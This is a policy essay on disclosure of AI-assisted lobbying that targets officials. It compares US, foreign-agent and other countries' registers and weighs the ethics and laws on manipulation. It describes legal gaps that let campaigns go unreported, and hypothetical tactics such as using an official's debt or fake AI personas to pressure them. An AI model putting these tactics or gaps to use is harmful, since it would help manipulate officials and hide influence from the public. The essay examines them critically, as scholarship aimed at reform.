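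If a company buys a ranking of persuadable policymakers to decide whom to visit, the ranking probably counts as a lobbying cost. The U.S. Code's *Title 2—The Congress* defines lobbying activities to include planning, research and other background work intended for use in contacts with officials. That definition seems to cover the ranking, although it doesn't mention software. If the company subscribed to software that its staff also used for other work, it would have to estimate in good faith how much of the cost was for lobbying.

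Readers of the report still couldn't tell that the company had bought a ranking, because the report gives a single total, rounded to the nearest $10,000. That total also depends on which of two accounting methods the company uses.

| Cost | Counted under the disclosure act's method | Counted under the tax-law method |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Lobbyists' pay and overheads | $30,000 | $30,000 |
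| Media fees for advertisements | Nothing | $100,000 |
| Total in the report | $40,000 | $140,000 |

A company that chooses to report its lobbying under the tax-law definition must count what it spends on appeals to the public. Two companies could therefore run identical campaigns but report totals that differ by $100,000 if only one uses that definition.

The seller of a ranking of persuadable policymakers would not appear in a lobbying disclosure report. In one example from the disclosure guidance, a lawyer spends 25 percent of his time for a client on lobbying activities but isn't a lobbyist because he contacts no officials. The same would apply to an analyst who spent all day ranking legislators but contacted no officials.

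Some ways of collecting data on officials also fall outside the definition of a lobbying contact. The guidance describes a company that hires recent graduates to read prepared survey questions to congressional staff. These conversations aren't lobbying contacts because the questions only seek information. A company that profiles officials could use such surveys to find out which offices are undecided. The cost of the surveys might still count as lobbying if they were meant to support later contacts.

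The 12 members can learn slightly more than the public. If a member or aide asks, the lobbyist must say whether they are registered and name the client, but doesn't have to explain why the company chose that office.

### Campaigns that nobody has to report

The company could run almost the same campaign without registering. If the chief executive made all 12 visits but spent only 5 percent of her time on lobbying, she would fall below the 20 percent threshold for counting as a lobbyist. The company might then have no lobbyists and file nothing, however much it spent. The same would be true if 12 employees made one visit each, because a person must make more than one contact to count as a lobbyist.

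GAO's annual audit of lobbying disclosures mainly tests whether registered lobbyists can support what they reported. GAO is not required to identify lobbyists who failed to register, or to determine whether reports cover all the lobbying that took place.

Most lobbyists can document what they disclose. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) checked a random sample of 101 reports from more than 71,000 covering the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. Lobbyists had documents confirming their income or expenses for an estimated 94 percent of reports. They could document lobbying the House for 82 percent of the reports that listed it. A missing document doesn't prove that a report was false, since the law doesn't require lobbyists to keep any.

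GAO also estimated that 22 percent of reports may have failed to properly disclose a lobbyist's past government job, with a margin of error of up to 9 percentage points. A past job is one of the few clues in these reports about which offices a lobbyist can easily reach.

Enforcement is light. By December 2025, federal prosecutors in Washington had received 12,391 referrals about missing reports for 2016 to 2025, and lobbyists had filed the missing reports in about 46 percent of these cases. Many of the unresolved cases involve people who no longer lobby for the firm. The prosecutors' office told GAO that it had adequate resources and legal powers, but reported no civil or criminal enforcement actions against lobbyists in 2025.

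Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma, in *Detecting shadow lobbying*, tried to find undisclosed lobbying by examining the bills themselves. Of 92,361 bills introduced since 2000, 58,452 had some recorded lobbying. The researchers trained a model to distinguish bills with at least 50 records of lobbying from bills with none. They then used it to estimate which bills without records had probably been lobbied, and inferred that a sizeable number had.

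However, the heavily lobbied bills averaged about 5,700 words, compared with 1,100 for bills without lobbying records. The model may therefore have learned to recognise long, important bills rather than traces of lobbying. Nobody has a list of secretly lobbied bills to check its predictions against. Even a correct prediction wouldn't prove that anyone broke the law, because a campaign like the chief executive's is legal.

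### A foreign government's campaign

The public would learn much more if a foreign government hired a Washington firm to run the same campaign. The firm would have to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) and file a sworn statement every six months, as the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)* (2026) explains.

BGR Government Affairs' *Supplemental Statement* (2026) covers the firm's work for foreign clients, including the embassies of Qatar and Somalia, in the six months to 31 May 2026. The form has columns for the date, contact, method and purpose of each political activity. It also itemises payments made for each client, such as $12,000 a month to a consulting company for work on behalf of Somalia's embassy. It includes a question on whether the firm used advertising campaigns, and the firm must give the Justice Department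 copies of its informational materials.

In the invented campaign, this would reveal the 12 contacts, who sold the ranking and the text of the advertisements. The payment for the ranking would be harder to spot if the firm used one software subscription for all its clients. The public still wouldn't see the ranking or the 28 members the firm passed over.

BGR also appears in GAO's sample of domestic reports, as a lobbyist for the cereal company WK Kellogg. The firm must therefore report its individual contacts for Qatar, but only the chambers of Congress and agencies it contacts for Kellogg.

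The Washington Examiner's table of FARA contacts, *Registrants Political Activities as of 10/21/2025* (2025), shows how detailed these records can be. In August 2025, a law firm working for Bahrain's embassy phoned an aide to Representative Joe Wilson. The next day it phoned Representative Rich McCormick's chief of staff, and the day after that it dropped in on him. But the table gives the purpose of all three contacts only as "NDAA", the annual defence bill. Domestic lobbyists are supposed to be more specific, since a bill number alone is not enough under the guidance. Freeman and Cleveland-Stout (2024) propose that FARA reports describe activities more precisely and give each office a unique identifier, which would make contacts easier to count.

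FARA reports can also be slow to appear. BGR filed its statement on 12 June 2026, so a contact made on 1 December 2025 would have taken more than six months to appear. Many foreign interests don't file these reports. A foreign company's lobbyist who registers under the Lobbying Disclosure Act is exempt from FARA if the work isn't for a foreign government or political party. Someone running fake online personas for a foreign government would be unlikely to register. Wilful violations can lead to five years in prison, but *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes recent criminal enforcement as relatively quiet.

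### The same campaign in other countries

Canada's Lobbying Act requires registered lobbyists to file monthly reports of arranged conversations with ministers, members of Parliament and senior officials. If the company's lobbyists visited 12 members of Parliament in January, the public would know the members' names, the dates and the subjects by mid-February. These reports don't include emails or meetings with an ordinary member's aide. The company would also have to declare in its registration that it was urging the public to contact officials, but not where it had advertised.

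Chile's 2014 lobbying law requires officials, including members of Congress, to publish their meetings with lobbyists, along with who attended, whom they represented and what they discussed. Lobbyists therefore can't keep a meeting secret just by not filing a report. Officials must also treat people who request meetings on the same subject equally. A rival group that saw a company's meetings in the published records could use this rule to request a meeting on the same subject.

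Members of the European Parliament must publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists about parliamentary business. The company would join the EU's Transparency Register, list the main laws it was trying to influence, and give a range for its estimated annual lobbying costs. The 2021 agreement that governs the register covers commissioned research and communication campaigns, so those costs would include the ranking and the advertisements. Since October 2025, EU law has also required paid advertisements designed to influence legislation to name their sponsor.

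In the United Kingdom, the public might learn nothing about a company's lobbying from the lobbying register. The 2014 act that created the register covers consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of paying clients, but not a company's own staff or contacts with ordinary members of Parliament. If the company hired a consultant who wrote to a minister, the register would list the company but not the minister or the subject. Government departments separately publish lists of ministers' meetings.

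| System | The 12 contacts | The ranking | The advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, domestic client | Only the chamber | Hidden in a total | In the total under one accounting method |
| US, foreign government | Each contact | Itemised payment | Copies filed |
| Canada | Arranged conversations with members | Not shown | General declaration only |
| Chile | Meetings, published by members | Not shown | Not shown |
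| European Parliament | Scheduled meetings, published by members | Hidden in a cost range | Sponsor named on each one |
| UK | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, revised its recommendation on lobbying in 2024 to cover indirect influence as well as direct contact with officials. The recommendation isn't binding, and member countries have very different lobbying registers.

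None of these registers would show why the company chose those 12 members. A journalist could make a reasonable guess after seeing that most of them sat on one committee or had narrow majorities. American domestic reports don't allow such a guess. Serlin and You inferred contacts from donations, and they estimate that lobbying has a small effect on votes and slightly strengthens the link between members' votes and opinion in their districts. Records of actual contacts would show whether that reassuring result depends on the inference from donations.

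### Disclosure also supplies data for targeting

Records that let the public see whom lobbyists target also help other lobbyists choose targets. In the invented campaign, the company paid $12,000 for a ranking of 40 members and chose 12 to lobby. If it ran the campaign in Canada, a rival could find those 12 names in the free monthly reports and counter-lobby the same members without buying any software.

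Software could also combine years of records to estimate which officials meet with newcomers, which aides handle an issue and who usually sees whom. The foreign lobbying reports that Liu studied include failed requests for meetings, so a targeting company could use them to predict which officials would agree to meet. Registers that list only completed meetings are less useful for this, because an official with 50 recorded meetings may have accepted nearly every request or turned down hundreds.

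Neither kind of record says much about persuadability, because lobbyists choose whom to approach.

Public records may also help small groups more than large firms, which already have their own meeting notes. If a tenants' association can see that a developer has met the housing committee's chair three times, it knows to approach the chair first.

Publishing the records later would reduce their value to rival lobbyists, but it would also make them less useful to the public. Opponents can respond to a company's lobbying if the records appear before a vote, whereas six months afterwards voters can only hold members to account for a decision already made. It is easier to limit the information about individual aides. Identifying each office and the rank of the person contacted, instead of naming junior staff, would preserve most of the information voters need while giving profiling software less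 data.

### Bills in Congress

No bill introduced in Congress in 2025 or 2026 appears to address the use of AI to target officials. The closest is the *Lobbyist Loophole Closure Act*, introduced in the House in January 2026. It would reduce the share of working time that makes someone a lobbyist from 20 percent to 10 percent. It would also treat paid advisers as having made a contact that someone else made on their advice, but only if they had the authority to direct or substantially influence the contact and knew that it took place.

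A strategist who told a company which 12 members to visit, and heard how the visits went, might have to register. A software company that sold a ranking of members and never learned how the client used it probably would not. A chief executive who spent 5 percent of her time on lobbying would be exempt.

On 16 December 2025, the Senate passed two bills about foreign influence. U.S. Congress' *S. 856* (2025) would make lobbyists name any foreign government or party that helps direct their lobbying. U.S. Congress' *S. 865* (2025) would make them state whether they are using the exemption from the Foreign Agents Registration Act. Another Senate bill, summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide greater controls and restrictions on revolving door lobbying*, would require organisations with more than three registered lobbyists to list the former members of Congress and senior aides they pay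 at least $100,000 a year. None of these proposals would reveal which officials a domestic company had contacted.

Senator Elizabeth Warren's Anti-Corruption and Public Integrity Act, first announced in 2018, would have required lobbyists to disclose their meetings with officials and the documents they provided, according to State and Federal Communications (2026). Those documents could have shown whether a company was making different promises to different members of Congress.

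### What else lobbyists could disclose

Requiring domestic lobbyists to name the offices they contact would probably be the most useful reform. The added work looks manageable, since firms such as BGR already do this for foreign clients. Of 95 lobbyists who answered GAO's question about the current quarterly reports, 85 said complying was very or somewhat easy. If a typical report covered 20 contacts and each took three minutes to record, the new rule would add an hour of work per quarter. The government would also have to pay for a searchable database, a cost the Congressional Research Service raises when discussing similar proposals for FARA.

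A more serious objection is that disclosure may discourage people from exercising their constitutional right to petition the government. A group may be afraid to criticise an agency if its meetings with the agency's overseers become public. Disclosure restricts petitioning less than a ban would, and in 1954 the Supreme Court upheld an earlier lobbying disclosure law. But the court read that law as covering only direct communication with Congress, so rules for contacts with officials are easier to defend in court than rules for appeals to the public. Spending thresholds would exempt most ordinary citizens, and current law already exempts whistleblowers and people asking for help with their own benefits.

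Some lobbyists would still find ways around the rule. They might send emails where the law covers only meetings, or have the chief executive make the visits. If both lobbyists and officials had to report meetings, auditors could compare the two sets of records, and hiding a meeting would require both people to break the rules.

Requiring lobbyists to disclose the AI tools they used would be inexpensive but would reveal little. If the rule covered any use of AI, nearly all lobbyists would report some, because they use it to summarise bills and correct spelling. A narrower rule could cover only software that scores or ranks officials, but a consultant could rank the same officials by hand in a spreadsheet without having to disclose it, even if the effect on them was the same. Requiring detailed descriptions of the scores would also expose a group's strategy to its opponents, which strengthens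 the objection that disclosure rules burden the right to petition.

A rule on profiling data could require lobbyists to list the information they bought about officials, the seller and the price. The payments listed in FARA statements show that this is practical. The rule would be most useful if it required lobbyists to distinguish voting records from personal information such as home addresses or spending habits, which the public has much more reason to worry about. However, it could miss many of the profiles that lobbyists make themselves, because a lobby that collected free public records and analysed them with a general-purpose model would have no purchase to report.

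## When targeting an official is wrong, and which rules forbid it

Good advocates learn about the people they want to persuade. A teacher asking her senator for school funding will do better if she knows that he sits on the budget committee and used to teach. Few people would object to her choosing him and tailoring her message to him, so if some targeting is wrong, it must be for another reason. Three hypothetical cases help to identify that reason.

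- A patients' group reads an interview in which a legislator described her adult son's epilepsy. It writes to her about a bill on epilepsy research and mentions the interview.
- A company buys data on a legislator's spending and infers that she has fallen behind on her mortgage. Its lobbyist arranges to see her when she is shortest of money, and remarks that the company is hiring people with her husband's skills.
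- A foreign government compiles profiles of all 25 members of a committee that oversees arms exports, covering their views, friendships and grudges.

### Exploiting a weakness

One objection is that targeting can steer officials through their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's judgement, and coercion removes the acceptable alternatives. Manipulation usually also exploits a weakness in how someone decides and is aimed at particular people. Neither feature is essential, but close targeting makes a practice more worrying because it fits the individual's weak points. A manipulative message can be true, as when someone brings up a real source of guilt from the past to win an argument with their partner.

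The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too hard to define. He asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that people can safely assume the warnings are there to discourage smoking. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid officials for the warnings to get smokers to drink instead, that assumption would be false and the influence would be hidden.

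Legislators can likewise assume that lobbyists read their interviews, so the patients' group hides nothing by sending its letter. Suppose instead that the group's software detected from social media that the legislator's son was in hospital, and the group held its letter until that week without saying why. The group would still be using public information, but the legislator would not know that it had picked the moment when she was least able to think clearly.

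Susser and colleagues judge that Uber's messages urging drivers to keep working were not manipulative, because drivers could see what Uber was doing. They would worry if Uber secretly timed such messages to when drivers had unpaid bills, which is much like what the lobbyist does to the legislator.

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation interferes with how a person decides, even if the decision stays the same. Their objection would therefore apply even if the official would have voted the company's way anyway. Because outsiders can rarely tell whether an attempt worked, Susser and colleagues recommend judging the practice by whether the influencer tried to hide it, exploited a weakness and targeted an individual. Evidence that tailoring adds little persuasion therefore doesn't excuse the company, although it suggests that such attempts may do less damage than people fear.

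Christiano, in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, puts more weight on the target's condition. He defines wrongful manipulation as knowingly using a flaw in someone's reasoning, one they don't notice or can't correct, to move them in a direction they would otherwise reject. Well-informed and cautious people are hard to manipulate, especially if they can ask others for advice, so by this standard legislators are better protected than most voters. But a legislator who is well briefed on mortgage regulation may still worry about her own mortgage, and a manipulator could exploit that worry.

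The foreign government's profiles do not influence anyone by themselves. Embassies have long kept notes on legislators, and using the profiles to prepare an ambassador for open meetings is ordinary diplomacy. Approaching the legislators through fake personas like those the GoLaxy documents describe would be manipulation.

### Unequal influence

Targeting can be open and honest but still unfair. Christiano argues that citizens should have equal shares of effective political power, and that inequality is defensible only if it leaves the less powerful with more power than they would otherwise have. Part of that power is understanding how politics affects one's interests and having the means to spread information. Spreading information is expensive, so wealthy people do more of it. Christiano is writing about messages to voters, but his reasoning extends easily to messages to officials.

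In *Political Quality*, Estlund doubts that equal influence is the right goal. A legislature could achieve it by flipping a coin or by voting without discussion. People don't generally regret the extra influence that others gain by offering good reasons. Estlund argues that if equalising influence requires less discussion, the loss in the quality of decisions may outweigh the gain in fairness.

Suppose a company and a charity each give a committee two briefs on a bill. After both buy new software, the company provides eight and the charity three. Estlund's argument gives some reason to welcome the increase from four briefs to 11, but the charity's share has fallen from half to 27 percent. If the committee reads everything, the charity's third brief may still help it. If the staff have time for only four briefs and pick them at random, they will read about one of the charity's on average,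 instead of two.

Estlund accepts that extreme inequality also damages decisions. His argument works best for public discussion, where opponents can correct each other. A private brief written for one member adds less, because opponents cannot answer it.

The inequality objection barely applies to any single letter. Benn and Lazar argue in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* that objections to AI-driven influence are stronger when they concern the whole system instead of individual interactions. One company's ranking of 40 legislators may do no harm, but if every large company has such a ranking and no tenants' association does, the system could be unfair even if every lobbyist behaves well. The foreign government is a simpler case because it has no claim to any share of another country's political power.

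### Bending an institution from its purpose

In *Institutional Corruption Defined*, Lessig (2013) defines institutional corruption as a systematic, strategic influence that diverts an institution from its purpose or makes it less effective. He compares this influence to a magnet beside a compass. The influence may be legal, and everyone involved may mean well.

Thompson (2018), in *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, identifies three features that distinguish it from bribery:

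- The official's gain is useful in the job, such as a campaign contribution, instead of personal.
- The outsider gets access more than a specific decision.
- The link between the two tends to undermine legitimate procedures, whatever anyone's motives.

Thompson's main example is five US senators who intervened with regulators on behalf of Charles Keating, a savings-and-loan owner who had contributed to their campaigns. This kind of corruption is hard to recognise because senators are supposed to raise campaign money and help constituents.

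The idea applies to lobbying that subsidises a legislator's work. Suppose a company's software identifies the committee offices with the fewest experienced staff, and its lobbyists offer those offices free draft amendments. Every office welcomes the help and nobody takes a bribe, but after a few years the committee may be unable to write rules for the industry without its help.

Critics ask who decides which procedures are legitimate. Thompson replies that people with different theories of democracy still agree on some basics, such as a fair opportunity to take part in decisions and hold representatives to account. These basics settle clear cases, but they leave much to argue about in the case of a free draft. Lessig also warns that labeling an influence corrupting isn't enough to justify stopping it, because the remedy may do more harm than the influence itself.

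The company with the mortgage data is closer to ordinary corruption, since a job for the legislator's husband would be a personal gain.

### The right to petition

Americans and companies both have a constitutional right to petition the government. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a ban on corporate spending on election messages. The majority wrote, "Ingratiation and access, in any event, are not corruption." It reasoned that representatives naturally favour the voters and contributors who support their policies, and that a theory of corruption based on favouritism or influence would have no limit.

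The ruling concerned what election spending the government may ban. It did not address lobbying or profiling, or what a lobbyist ought to do. Wertheimer and Simon (2025) argue in *How Supreme Court Chief Justice Roberts and Former Justice Kennedy Knowingly Misrepresented* that the court's earlier precedent treated buying influence over officeholders as corruption. The majority left open whether the government has a compelling interest in preventing foreign influence on American politics.

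In *We will get nowhere in the lobbying debate*, Parvin regards lobbying as a fundamental part of democratic decision-making, but wants safeguards so that economic power doesn't simply become political power. That seems a better starting point for regulation than a ban on sending chosen officials messages designed for them, which would apply to the teacher and the patients' group as well as the company. Existing rules mostly restrict particular methods: payments, some uses of personal data, and deception.

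### Bribes, gifts and debts

American bribery law forbids corruptly offering an official "anything of value" to influence an official act. A job for a legislator's husband could qualify, but prosecutors would have to prove that the company offered it in exchange for something, and the lobbyist only mentioned that the company was hiring. Trading a job for access would be even harder to prosecute, because the Supreme Court held in *McDonnell v. United States* (2016) that arranging a meeting is not, by itself, an official act.

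House and Senate rules bar members and their staff from accepting most gifts from lobbyists, and since 2007 the law has also barred registered lobbyists from knowingly offering gifts that those rules forbid. Campaign contributions and briefing materials are exempt. None of these rules restricts what a lobbyist may know about an official.

Other laws restrict some of that knowledge. Credit bureaus may supply a person's credit report only for permitted purposes, such as lending or hiring, and lobbying isn't one of them. But a data broker's guess about someone's finances, based on shopping or location records, may fall outside the law on credit reports. The company might not need a broker, because members of Congress must publicly report most debts above $10,000. The law that requires these disclosures forbids using them for commercial purposes or to establish anyone's credit rating, so a lobbying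 firm that used them to score members' financial stress could be breaking it.

Bribery law applies to the foreign government's agents too, and they may have to register. Britain's National Security Act 2023 goes further by making it a crime to use coercion or misrepresentation for a foreign power to interfere with someone's public duties. Misrepresentation includes lying about one's identity, so the offence could cover a fake persona but not a profile that a government compiled and never used.

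### Files on officials in European law

The most relevant case under European data protection law is the €400,000 fine that France's regulator, the CNIL, imposed on the agrochemical company Monsanto in July 2021. The fine concerned a lobbying file on more than 200 people who could influence the debate on renewing Europe's approval of the weedkiller glyphosate. They included politicians, journalists, researchers, farmers and environmental activists, according to Guérin-François in *A file for lobbying purposes*. The file scored each person from 1 to 5 on influence, credibility and support for Monsanto, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines. These scores did not measure how persuadable each person was.

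According to the CNIL, lobbyists may keep such a file without asking for consent if the people in it could reasonably expect to be there because of their public role. But the lobbyists have to tell them about the file so that they can refuse to be in it, as Knysna-Plett Herald's *France fines Monsanto for illegally running watch lists* (2021) explains. Monsanto had told nobody, and BloombergQuint's *Monsanto Fined For Illegally Keeping Tabs on Politicians, Media* quotes the CNIL as saying that the company stopped only after journalists revealed the file.

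FleishmanHillard, a public relations firm, had compiled the list. Monsanto's owner, Bayer, argued that Monsanto was therefore not responsible for informing the people on it (Newman, 2021, *Bayer contests Monsanto's 'data controller' definition in French GDPR probe*). The CNIL disagreed, and also penalised Monsanto for its inadequate contract with the firm. A company that commissions a ranking of officials from a software supplier probably can't avoid these duties either. Lawyers hired by Bayer found nearly 1,500 people on similar lists, mostly in the EU, but no evidence of illegal surveillance.

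This rule requires disclosures that lobbying registers don't. If the company that ranked 40 legislators did so in the EU, it would normally have to notify all 40, including the 28 it never visited. Each could ask for a copy of the profile and object to it. The public would still learn nothing unless a legislator spoke up. The fine came to less than €2,000 for each person on the French list, which a large company might regard as a tolerable cost.

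The law is stricter about data on political opinions and health. Organisations may process it only under an exception, such as the one for data "manifestly made public by the data subject". That exception clearly covers a legislator's votes and speeches, but not a private opinion that software infers from the legislator's friendships. The EU's Court of Justice has also limited what a public remark permits. In 2024, it ruled that a man who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event had not thereby allowed Meta to use other data about it for advertising.

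Strictly, the exception would not cover the patients' group if it kept a note that the legislator's son has epilepsy. She made his diagnosis public, but he is the data subject and may have said nothing about it himself. The group would therefore need another legal basis, even though its letter is the least objectionable conduct in the three cases.

Debt isn't a protected category, so the company would have to show that its interest in the mortgage data outweighed the legislator's privacy. It would probably fail, because politicians can expect lobbyists to record their votes but have little reason to expect them to record missed payments.

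### Advertising and AI rules

Under the EU's political advertising rules, advertisements meant to influence legislation or regulation must disclose their sponsor, how much the sponsor paid, and whether they are targeted, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force*. According to European Sources Online, the regulation's limits on targeting apply to online political advertising that uses personal data. Advertisers need a person's explicit consent for such targeting and may not profile people by their political opinions.

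Quorum suggested aiming advertisements at the building where many House members work. A lobbying group that used phone locations to do this around the European Parliament would need consent from everyone it targeted. But it could probably use the same profiles to write private letters or plan meetings, since these are hard to describe as advertising.

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort someone's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Harm to other people counts, so a vote that exposed residents to pollution might qualify. But someone would in effect have to show that a particular legislator would have decided differently without the technique,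 which nobody can observe directly. Susser and colleagues, by contrast, would condemn a manipulative practice whether or not it worked. It's also unclear whether the ban covers software that only advises a human lobbyist.

A separate ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". A legislator behind on her mortgage could try to rely on this ban, but it seems meant to protect much poorer people.

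The act also imposes extra duties on high-risk systems, including those meant to influence how people vote. This category doesn't cover lobbying, because the text refers to people "in the exercise of their vote in elections or referenda", which doesn't include legislators voting on bills. Even if it did, a ranking that only the lobbyist sees would probably be exempt, because the act exempts tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for organising a campaign.

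### Professional codes and AI developers' policies

Lobbyists' own codes come closest to covering the company's hint about a job. The code attached to the EU's Transparency Register forbids lobbyists to seek decisions dishonestly or through undue pressure, and those who break it can be removed from the register. In the United States, professional bodies such as the National Institute for Lobbying & Ethics ask lobbyists to be truthful and to avoid undermining trust in government, but their codes are voluntary and mostly affect lobbyists who already want to follow them.

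AI developers can also restrict lobbying through their terms of use. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy prohibited lobbying. A month earlier, Anthropic had dropped a broad ban on lobbying content because it also blocked legitimate policy work, but kept its bans on deception and on targeting voters. Read literally, OpenAI's policy prohibited the patients' group from using ChatGPT for its letter, while Anthropic's might have allowed the company to rank legislators with Claude. A developer can suspend a customer's account, but it can't cut off people who download an open-weight model and run it themselves.

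| Rule | Patients' group | Company with mortgage data | Foreign government |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bribery and gift rules | Allow the letter | Forbid a job offered in exchange for a vote | Forbid payments, not profiles |
| EU data protection law | May restrict notes on the son's health | Probably forbids using the data | Hard to enforce |
| EU political advertising rules | Cover advertisements, probably not the letter | Probably don't cover the meeting | Cover advertisements, not profiles |
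| EU AI Act's bans | Allow the letter | Might apply if AI caused a harmful decision | Might cover AI personas, not profiles |
| EU AI Act's high-risk category | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply to votes on bills |

### What offices can do for themselves

Legal rules mostly take effect after someone discovers the targeting, so officials also need defences of their own. Thompson argues that when an institution gets something it needs from a compromising source, reformers have to find another source. Drug research needs funding, for example, but the money doesn't have to come directly from drug companies. Legislators likewise need policy information and drafting help, and they would have less of both if they simply stopped seeing lobbyists.

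More expert staff would supply some of it. The company in the earlier disclosure example spent $142,000 on one campaign, roughly what a legislature might pay a committee specialist for a year. A specialist who has followed drug pricing for a decade can tell a member what a lobbyist's brief leaves out. But specialists are worth lobbying too, and many eventually take better-paid jobs at the companies they deal with.

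An independent advisory body gives every legislator the same facts. The US Congress had one, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 until Congress withdrew its funding in 1995. The Government Accountability Office now does some of the same work. Legislators may well use such advice, since a nonpartisan staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship in one of the earlier experiments. The advisers must have access to technical information without depending on the industry's goodwill, which is difficult for subjects such as unreleased AI models.

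An open calendar helps the office as well as the public. If an aide sees 11 meetings with companies about a bill and one with patients, she can call the people she hasn't heard from. Committee members could also keep lobbyists' letters in a shared file and use software to quickly find incompatible promises. Neither measure would reveal a fake persona that befriended a member online, so offices also need to verify the identity of people they know only through messages.

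Officials' personal weaknesses, such as debt, need a different defence. Governments check for serious debt when vetting employees for secret work, because a person short of money is easier to pressure. Members of Congress don't go through that vetting, and voters would reasonably object if an agency could disqualify the people they elect. A legislature could instead offer members confidential financial advice and let them report a suspicious approach without making their debts public.
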